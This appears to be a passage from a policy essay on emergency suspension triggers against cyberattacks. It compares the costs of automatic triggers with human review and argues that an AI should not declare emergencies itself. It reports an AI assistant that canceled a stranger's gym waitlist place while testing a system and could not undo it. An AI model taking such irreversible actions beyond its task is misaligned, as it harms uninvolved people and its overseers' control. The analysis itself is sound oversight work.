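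Suppose each minute of delay costs $200,000, so that waiting 15 minutes for the desk costs $3 million per real attack. Suppose also that an automatic trigger fires falsely nine times for every real attack. If each false suspension costs $500,000, the nine false alarms cost $4.5 million and waiting is cheaper. If a ten-minute suspension costs only $100,000, they cost $900,000 and the automatic trigger is cheaper. Nobody has reliable figures for these costs, but the example shows why an automatic power should be brief and easy to reverse. Some actions have lasting effects that are hard to reverse. Lu and Bengio describe an AI assistant in Australia that tested a gym's booking system by canceling a stranger's place on a waitlist, and then could not restore it.

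An automatic trigger would also give attackers a new target. Someone who knew the thresholds could route an attack through an innocent firm's server to get the server suspended. The desk could correct the mistake within minutes, and the compensation would cover the firm's losses, but the attacker could repeat the attack.

None of this would stop an attack that did permanent damage within seconds. Letting the AI declare the emergency itself would save time, but the decision would then depend on how the AI interprets the evidence while it is failing at its task. Several of Anthropic's models misjudged their surroundings in that position. The company would do better to protect against such fast attacks by spending its money on defenses that need no declaration, such as offline backups and substations that staff can run by hand.
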